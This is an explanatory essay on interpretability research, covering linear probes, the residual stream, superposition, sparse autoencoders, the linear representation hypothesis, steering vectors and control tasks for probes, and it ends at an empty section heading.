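# What makes a learned feature interpretable: linear decodability and the role of human concepts

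## What are features, probes and concepts?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the network ends up computing, and they can learn little about that by reading the weights. Researchers therefore study the intermediate results of the computation, and they often report that a network "represents" a property such as the sentiment of a film review or the position of the pieces on a game board. Their usual evidence is that a simple linear classifier can recover the property from those intermediate results. How strong this evidence is depends on what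 "feature" means, and researchers have not agreed on a definition.

### Activations and the residual stream

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. An *activation* is the list that a layer computes for one input. A list of four thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and lengths and angles are still defined there. Researchers call this space the layer's activation space.

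Language models, the networks behind chatbots, predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all of them have a design called the transformer, in which every token has a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It begins as a learned list for the token, the embedding. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

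new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

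Layers read the residual stream by taking weighted sums of its entries, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Individual coordinates are therefore not special, and researchers look instead for a *direction*, a fixed vector in activation space along which they can measure how strongly a feature is present. This vector need not align with any coordinate.

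### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, while leaving the network unchanged. The most common kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no property, it predicts yes when the total is above zero. A property is *linearly decodable* at a layer if a linear probe predicts it well from that layer's activations.

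Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations separate praise from complaint. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences labelled as one or the other, records the activation at one layer for each, and fits the probe's weights to minimise its errors on these examples. The probe is then scored on sentences it has not seen, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise its training set. If half the test sentences are praise, guessing gives 50%, so the probe's accuracy should be compared with that figure.

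Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They attached a probe after each block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and used each probe to predict the object in the picture. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error rate then fell almost steadily through the network, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

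### Two bits and their XOR

A small example shows what a linear probe can and cannot read. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. To read *a*, a probe puts all its weight on *a* and tests whether the result exceeds ½. To read "*a* and *b*", it adds the two numbers and tests whether the total exceeds 1½. But no threshold on a weighted sum can read "exactly one of *a* and *b*", a function called exclusive or (XOR).

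The four possible activations are the corners of a square. The two corners where XOR is true are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. To prove this algebraically, suppose some weights *u* and *v* and a constant *c* made *ua* + *vb* + *c* positive exactly when XOR is true. Then *u* + *c* and *v* + *c* are both positive, so their sum, *u* + *v* + 2*c*, is positive. At the other two corners, *c* and *u* + *v* + *c* must both be zero or less, so their sum, which is also *u* + *v* + 2*c*, must be zero or less. This is a contradiction, so no such weights and constant exist. The best linear probe classifies three of the four corners correctly.

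Now give the activation a third coordinate that holds the product *ab*.

| *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* | Exactly one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

With the product *ab* as an extra coordinate alongside the bits *a* and *b*, a linear probe can compute XOR exactly as *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. A network can produce *ab* with one ReLU neuron, a common type that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Given the input *a* + *b* − 1, the neuron outputs 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

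The product adds no information, since anyone who knows *a* and *b* can compute it, but it changes the form in which the information is available. Alain and Bengio observed the same thing in full-sized networks, where a layer can never contain more information about the input than the layer before it, yet later layers are far easier for a linear probe to read. A linear probe's failure on the two-number activation therefore does not prove that XOR is missing from it. Success with a stronger probe would also be hard to interpret, because a probe with a hidden neuron could compute *ab* itself, leaving it unclear whether the network or the probe was responsible.

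### What people mean by a feature

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observed that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something about the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second its content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four vehicles in current use: single neurons, directions, the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary (explained below), and the nodes of a circuit, which is a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour. It is clearest to use *feature* for the content, meaning a property of the input that a researcher claims the activations encode, and *direction* for the vector.

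Researchers disagree about what makes an encoding count as a feature. Some require only that a probe can read the property from the activations. Others require that the network computes with the encoding, so that changing it would change the output. Many also expect a feature to be something a person can recognise. The same encoding often meets all three criteria, but not always.

A probe can read a property from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that property. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small classifier of handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The probes could already identify the digits, and their error fell from 8% near the input to 2% deeper in the network.

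A network can also compute with a unit that people cannot make sense of. The MLP block applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which makes its neurons strong candidates for units of computation. Yet many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to people, a pattern called polysemanticity. A linear probe may also decode a property poorly even though people recognise it easily. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes Nanda and colleagues' study of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

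Formal definitions differ over which of these demands to include. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature seemed too broad to them, since it would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand seemed too narrow, because if AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on some chemical structure unknown to chemists, they would want to call that a feature too. They preferred to define a feature as whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own, though they admitted that this was "slightly circular". In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues include use in their definition. For them a feature is a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally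 affects it, so the digits in the random network would not qualify. Freiesleben's definition of representing a human concept, reproduced in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), similarly requires that the part of the model become active when instances of the concept appear, and that manipulating it change the role the concept plays in the prediction.

In ordinary use, a *concept* is a way of sorting things that a person can apply to new cases. Someone with the concept of sarcasm, for example, can recognize it in a letter they have never read. A *human concept* is one that people have. Barez and colleagues use the word "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units that people have no description for. A useful term for this broader sense is *machine concept*, meaning a distinction that a network makes and uses, whether or not people share it.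 An *alien concept* would be one that nobody could adequately translate into human terms.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic neurons may result from *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks, including one trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so superposition relies on few features being active at once. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active at strength 1, the reading for an absent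 neighbour is 0.31. A threshold can remove an error this small. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the reading is 0.62 for the absent feature between them and only 0.19 for each active one.

High-dimensional spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that if at most *k* of *m* features are active together, some multiple of *k*² log *m* dimensions is enough for linear readouts to recover them. For a fixed *k*, doubling the dimensions therefore roughly squares the number of features they can hold. It is less certain whether large language models store features this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks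 with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If features do overlap in this way, looking at neurons one by one will not find them, and a probe finds only the property that its maker thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* is a model that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. One part, the encoder, turns the activation *h* into a much longer list of strengths *z*. The other part, the decoder, multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction *ĥ*. In the standard version training minimises

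‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second pushes most strengths to zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. A person, or another language model, then looks at the texts on which a given direction is active and proposes a name for it. Interpretation comes at the end here, whereas with a probe it comes at the start, in the choice of labels.

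### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions have meanings came from work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that a network learns for each word. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and got a vector very close to "queen", as if one fixed step led from male to female words. They correctly answered almost 40% of their grammatical analogy questions this way, a striking result for a network not trained on analogies, though the pattern did not always hold. Later results were also uneven. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one.

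Alain and Bengio's probes extended the search from word lists to every layer of a network. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues stated the general claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, and called it the *linear representation hypothesis*. On their account, an activation is a sum, *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where each *W* is the direction of one feature and each *x* is its strength. The features may be complicated functions of the input. XOR could be such a feature if an earlier layer had computed it and written the result along its own direction. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, some of them on unrelated subjects, and 447 more that used it in 2025.

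The 2022 wording conflated two ideas, as Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single line. The second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A feature with several dimensions could also do this, such as one whose values lie around a circle. Olah thought the second idea was much more important.

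The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many features it covers. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses have directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them do. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Lee and colleagues cite counterexamples to the strong form, but they also complain that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a failure with one property in one model is compatible with other features having directions.

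Researchers in the field often assume the strong form without saying so. Anthropic reported a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features, including features for several San Francisco neighbourhoods. The language model had also learned about small coffee shops in the city, but no features for them had been found, and Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. This inference is valid only if everything a model has learned has its own direction. Under the weak form, the model could represent the coffee shops in some other format, and even a larger dictionary of directions might never contain them.

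## Why should a linear readout be the test of a feature?

A good reason to use linear probes is that they read an activation in much the same way as the network's next layer does. They are also easy to train and need little compute, which explains some of their popularity but does not make them a good test.

### What the next layer can read

A neuron in an MLP block computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, adds a constant, and then applies a nonlinear function. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum, so if some set of weights lets a probe tell complaints from praise, a neuron with those weights would compute the probe's score before applying its nonlinear function. Attention heads also begin with weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that the next layer can therefore pick out a feature in one step if the feature has a direction, but not if the network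 stores it nonlinearly. In the example of the two bits, if a layer holds only *a* and *b*, later layers have to compute XOR before they can use it.

DiCarlo and Cox made the same argument about the visual system in 2007. A neuron in the brain also responds, roughly, to a weighted sum of its inputs. All the possible views of one face form a curved surface in the space of neural activity, and at the eye the surfaces for different faces are tangled together. On their account, later visual areas untangle these surfaces until a linear readout can separate one face from another with a flat boundary.

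Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied a stricter version of this property, in which a concept keeps the same direction across contexts. For example, the direction for "square" can be measured among red shapes by subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares, and among blue shapes in the same way. If the two differences point in the same direction, the cosine of the angle between them is 1, and a probe that learned "square" from red shapes alone will tend to work on blue ones.

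The cosine falls when the layer also encodes the XOR of shape and colour. Suppose the shape difference has a part **s**, which is the same for both colours, and a perpendicular part **x**, which changes sign with colour. The red difference is **s** + **x** and the blue one is **s** − **x**, so their cosine is (*s*² − *x*²)/(*s*² + *x*²), where *s* and *x* are the lengths of the two parts. If *x* is half of *s*, the cosine is 0.6. Yang and colleagues report that this alignment improves along the ventral stream of macaques, the pathway used to recognise objects, as DiCarlo and Cox's account would predict. They also prove, for two common types of neuron, that the nonlinear step weakens the alignment. Bypassing that step made linear probes generalise better in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3.

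The argument from the next layer has limits. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* notes that a layer amounts to only one linear probe per neuron. If the previous layer stores far more features than the next layer has neurons, the next layer cannot read them all individually. It also may not read every feature that it could.

### How little a linear probe can compute

A linear probe cannot compute something like XOR itself, so its success is stronger evidence about the network than the success of a more flexible probe. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hewitt and Manning, who recovered the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree from a model's activations. Hewitt and Manning kept their probe linear so that it could not learn to parse sentences by itself. However, even a linear probe can fit labels unrelated to the network's task.

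Linear readability also survives any rotation or reversible stretching of activation space, because a new set of probe weights can undo the change. It may even hold across models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem about models that assign the same probabilities to the same texts. Under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in all such models or in none, so a linear feature found in one of them is not a quirk of its training run.

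### Directions that researchers have found

These arguments matter because linear probes have found many concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which a simple linear probe separated true statements from false ones across a range of topics and datasets. Another study in the survey probed copies of a model saved during training and found that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early. Lee and colleagues list linear encodings of the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books and the political leaning of texts. Their survey also covers a 2025 study by Agarwal, Navani and Barez of six properties, including truthfulness, flattery and refusal. In a model with 28 layers, both probing and steering (adding a vector to an activation to change the output) worked best at the fifteenth layer.

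Image models provide a more direct check on whether features combine by addition. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, then ran them through a vision transformer, an image model with the same basic design as a language model. The sum of the activations for the two separate pictures was close to the activation for the combined one. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. Over ten such examples, the sum matched the combined picture significantly better than the two separate pictures matched each other (*p* < 0.00001). Adding the raw pixels gave no such advantage (*p* ≈ 0.88), so the additive structure comes from the network rather than the images. Ten examples are few, though, and they all concern objects that sit side by side without affecting one another.

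### Why training would favour directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why learning to predict the next token should produce directions at all. They analysed the final step of a language model, where the model has one vector, *f*, for the text so far and another vector, *g*, for each token that could come next. It scores each token by the product *f* · *g*. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The total cancels when two tokens are compared:

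log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *f* · (*g*(queen) − *g*(king))

The odds between two words therefore depend only on the text's vector and the difference between the two word vectors.

Jiang and colleagues made a simplified model of language in which a list of yes-or-no concepts determines each token. The text so far settles some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for example, the next word is royal but could be male or female.

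Directions can arise from this in two ways. The first assumes that gender is independent of every other concept. After any text that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" against "king" should then be the same as the odds of "woman" against "man". In a model that has learned these odds, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" has the same product with every such *f* as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man". The two differences must therefore be identical, except in directions where none of these texts' vectors have a component. This would explain why Mikolov and colleagues found parallel differences between word vectors, but the odds are seldom so constant in real language.

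The second route does not require matching odds. Some texts determine the gender of the next word, so the correct probability of the wrong word is zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps widening the gap between the two words' scores. A gap of 6.9 makes the wrong word a thousand times less likely than the right one, and a gap of 13.8 makes it a million times less likely. The difference *g*(queen) − *g*(king) must have a large positive product with texts that call for a female word and a large negative product with texts that call for a male one.

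This is a classification problem, and training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whichever way reduces the error fastest. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the vector learned by gradient descent on such a problem ends up pointing in the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. That direction depends on the texts and not on the pair of words, so the difference *g*(woman) − *g*(man), which is trained on the same texts, turns towards it too. Jiang and colleagues proved that the cosine between the two differences approaches 1 as training goes on, provided that the text vectors stay fixed. They also proved that when the text vectors change during training, they line up with the same direction if training starts from suitable values.

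In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1.00. Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, using the same sentences in different languages. The average shift from French to Spanish sentences aligned better with the shift between French and Spanish words than with unrelated shifts, but much less closely than in the simulations. They attributed this to the complexity of real language and suggested that abstract concepts may not fit into one dimension.

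### From measuring a concept to changing it

People mean at least three things when they call a concept linear. They may mean that the differences between paired words are parallel, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how these are related in the last layer.

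If all the male–female word pairs differ along one direction, the equation for queen and king implies that the product of *f* with that direction gives the log-odds of the female word, up to a scale that depends on the pair. The direction found by subtracting word vectors is therefore already a linear probe for texts. It may also pick up fewer correlated concepts than a probe fitted to examples. If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, for example, a probe fitted to detect French might also pick up gender, whereas the difference between "king" and "roi" would not.

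Changing one concept without changing others can require a different vector from the one used to read it. Adding *v* to *f* shifts each concept's log-odds by the dot product of *v* with that concept's direction. Suppose the direction for gender is (1, 0) and the direction for capital letters is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) shifts the log-odds of both concepts by 1. Adding (1, −1) shifts the log-odds for gender by 1 and doesn't change those for capitals.

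Park and colleagues link the two vectors with a *causal inner product*. An inner product is a rule for multiplying vectors, and it determines which vectors count as perpendicular. A causal inner product makes any two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and capitalisation can. In the example, one such rule comes from the matrix *M* with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying (1, 1) by *M* gives (0, 1), whose ordinary product with (1, 0) is zero, so the two concepts are perpendicular under this rule. Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by *M* gives (1, −1), the vector that changes only gender. In general, the matrix of a causal inner product turns the direction that measures a concept into the vector that changes it.

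The usual way of measuring angles is unsuitable here because training does not determine the angles between concepts. Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the text vectors to compensate changes these angles but leaves every probability the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. A linear probe can still read gender after the stretching, but gender may no longer be perpendicular to capitalisation, so the claim that they are perpendicular needs a rule for measuring angles.

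Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb tenses, translations between languages, and gender. They estimated *M* from how the word vectors vary across the vocabulary, which required assuming that independent concepts are uncorrelated for a randomly chosen word. For each concept, they averaged the differences within all the word pairs but one, and checked whether the difference within the remaining pair pointed the same way. It matched the average much more closely than differences within random word pairs did, for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction didn't help to separate them. When they added the gender vector to the model's representation of the text "Long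 live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and when they added more of it, "king" dropped out of the top five.

They also reported that independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product. This is much weaker evidence, because random vectors are also nearly perpendicular in a model of this size. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the number in this model, typically have a cosine of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that near-perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where the theory predicts it should not. Lee and colleagues add that the rescaling used to estimate the inner product can make random vectors nearly perpendicular. The same objection applies to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park et al. extended the theory to more than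 900 concepts arranged in hierarchies, such as mammals within animals. It does not apply to the finding that word pairs for one concept point the same way, because those pairs were compared with random pairs.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three 2023 authors, also revises the link between measuring a concept and changing it. Changing an activation can leave the odds of "King" against "king" the same but still shift probability to an unrelated word such as "friend". The 2023 method calculated the change using variation across the whole vocabulary. The new method uses variation among the words the model currently considers likely, so the change depends on the text and follows a curved path through activation space. In tests on Gemma 3 and an image model, this disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the probe's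 direction did. Changing a concept cleanly may therefore require more than one fixed direction, even where a linear probe measures the concept well.

Other steering experiments suggest that a single direction is a poor fit for some concepts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried to steer a chat version of LLaMA-2 on 36 kinds of behaviour. For each, Braun averaged the differences between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not, then added this average to the model's activations during new runs. Steering was unreliable for many of the behaviours. It worked better when the individual differences pointed the same way, which Park and colleagues' theorems assume.

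### The last layer and the middle layers

The theorems of Jiang and Park rest on the formula for the final step, where the model multiplies its last activation by the word vectors, so they do not apply to any earlier layer. Yet Lee and colleagues found that experiments usually show the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in middle layers and get worse towards the end. For places and dates, accuracy stops improving about halfway through. Researchers have most often found nonlinear encodings in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. For now, a researcher who probes a middle layer cannot cite the theorems as a reason to expect linear features there.

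The argument about what the next layer can read does apply in the middle of a network, but it only gives a reason to expect linear features and does not guarantee them. Yang and colleagues offer some theory for hidden layers, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two concepts, such as shape and colour, and no nonlinear steps. Let ν be the ratio *x*²/*s*², which compares the XOR part with the shape part, and calculate it separately for the network's inputs and for the outputs it must learn. The cosine between the red and blue shape differences ends up at

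(1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

The alignment is perfect if either the inputs or the required outputs have no XOR part. If ν is 1 for the inputs and 0.04 for the outputs, the cosine settles at 0.67. Making the network deeper improves the alignment, but this does not by itself explain why linear structure should fade near the end of a language model. In a realistic image network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, the alignment rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. It may be better to treat a feature's linearity as a matter of degree.

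### Facts that often appear in the training data

Linear structure also depends on what the network was trained on. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen kinds of fact, such as countries' capitals and musicians' instruments. For each kind, they looked for one linear map from the model's mid-layer activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the final activation from which it predicts the answer ("trumpet"). This is more demanding than a yes-or-no probe because the same map has to work for every musician. They calculated the map from the model's response to small changes in eight example activations. They then used it to edit a subject's activation and counted how often the model switched to the intended answer, such as "guitar".

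They compared these success rates with the number of times the subject and the answer appeared together in the training text, which was about two trillion tokens for the OLMo models. Success correlated more strongly with this count (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for another model, GPT-J, and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo. It made no difference whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

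Stars and their constellations were an exception to the usual link between knowing a fact and encoding it linearly. The larger OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but edits with the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalled these facts in a way that the linear map did not capture. Merullo and colleagues report correlations, and they acknowledge that linear structure for common facts may be easier to find with current methods. But if frequency does matter, a test that requires linearity will tend to miss what a model has learned about rarely mentioned things.

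### How much room linear readouts need

Requiring features to be linearly readable also increases the number of dimensions needed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two claims that researchers often merge: that an activation is a sum of feature directions, and that a linear probe can recover each feature's strength from that sum. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough for linear probes, which is close to the lower bound of about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*). A nonlinear decoder can recover the features from only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions.

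Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear decoder needs about 200 dimensions when 20 of a million features are active at once, while about 5,500 are known to be enough for linear probes. With 40 active, the figures rise to 400 and 22,000. The gap remains even if the probe's output goes through one nonlinear step, as it does in a neuron.

A network can store a vast number of features that its next layer can read directly. But it could fit more features into the same space, or keep more of them active together, if later layers did some nonlinear decoding. Every feature would then have a direction, but linear probes would still misread many of them.

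The direction a probe uses may also differ from the direction along which the network writes the feature. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly because it cancels whatever "happy" contributes, even though "cat" has no component along the second axis. In high-dimensional spaces the two directions can be almost perpendicular. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the next layer could read the feature, but the probe's weights don't necessarily show the direction along which the network writes it.

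## When does a linear probe succeed without a matching feature?

A linear probe can do well by memorising its labels. If a layer is wide enough, a probe can also decode many properties from it, even if training did not put them there.

### Probes trained on random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising. They studied probes that use the activations of ELMo, a language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they created a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its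 accuracy on the random ones.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the probe used the extra capacity almost entirely to memorise. Cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. But even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

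The last row of the table comes from an untrained layer with random weights, which took ELMo's word vectors as input. The probe on ELMo's second layer was hardly more accurate on the real tags than the probe on this untrained layer. But it did much worse on the random tags, which suggests that it relied less on recognising individual words.

The untrained layer still had a selectivity of 20.6 because it passed on information already in the word vectors. High selectivity therefore doesn't show whether a layer computed a property or passed it along, although Barez and colleagues describe it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

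The random tags are also an odd baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal probe for that task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74% on random tags and 94% on real ones. This made it look less selective than the other probes, although a different test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The activations identify the word, so some of the success on random tags comes from the network.

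A control is more informative when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead it to the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

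### XORs of unrelated properties

Linear probes can also decode properties that a network has no apparent reason to compute, and memorising does not explain these cases. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to disprove a suggestion by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that when a language model encodes two properties linearly, it will often encode their XOR linearly too.

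Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" and recorded LLaMA-2's activations at the final full stop. One probe had to detect whether the text met exactly one of two conditions, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not". The model has no obvious use for this XOR (exclusive or). Yet linear probes were perfect or nearly perfect on every XOR that Marks tried, including whether exactly one of the words "true" and "banana" followed a passage of random text.

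A probe that can read only the two separate properties would reach about 75% accuracy, so the layer must contain more than those two properties. Others found weaker effects. In the comments on Marks's post, one researcher using a different model reported more than 90% on each separate property but no more than 75% on their XOR. Another exceeded 75% in the small model Pythia-70m only at the last layer, and only at one point in training.

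One explanation is that XORs become readable by chance because activations have so many dimensions. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) gave this some mathematical support in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They proved that a wide enough layer of neurons with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs linearly readable, as long as few inputs are on at once.

To see why, take two inputs, *a* and *b*, and divide the neurons into those whose weights for *a* and *b* have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. If only *a* is on, the weight for *b* makes no difference, so both groups respond equally strongly on average. If both are on, the same-sign group responds more strongly, because the two weights partly cancel in the other group. The difference between the groups' averages is therefore about zero unless both inputs are on, so it is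 a linear readout of *ab*. A probe that can also read *a* and *b* can compute XOR as *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

However, when Marks shuffled LLaMA-2's weights, probes no longer exceeded 75% accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and "not", so chance alone does not seem to explain the result in that model. Marks leaned towards the explanation that a trained model computes many other properties weakly related to the XOR, and a probe adds up these weak signals. A commenter suggested that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present, for example because some attention heads help to detect both. Shah thought that some XORs might be useful, since "not" reverses whether a statement is true. Nobody has settled the question, but under most of these explanations a readable XOR is a by-product of other computations.

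If the XOR of two properties is linearly readable, a probe for one of them can also fail on new data. For example, suppose we train a probe for truth only on statements without the word "not". On these statements, truth and the XOR of truth and "not" always agree, so the probe will put weight on both directions. On statements with "not", the XOR is the opposite of truth, so its direction pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. If activations vary as much along the XOR direction as along the truth direction, the two cancel and the probe does no better than chance.

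In Marks's data, activations varied less along the XOR directions than along the directions for the basic properties, which should limit how much the XOR directions hurt a probe's generalization. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements, but probes trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives a further reason why probes might favour the basic property. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. In a simplified version of the circuit the network learned, reading an XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large as reading a single input. Researchers usually penalise large weights when training probes, which should push the probes towards the basic property, though Newgas notes that some kinds of penalty can reverse this preference.

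### Why a wide random network is easy to read

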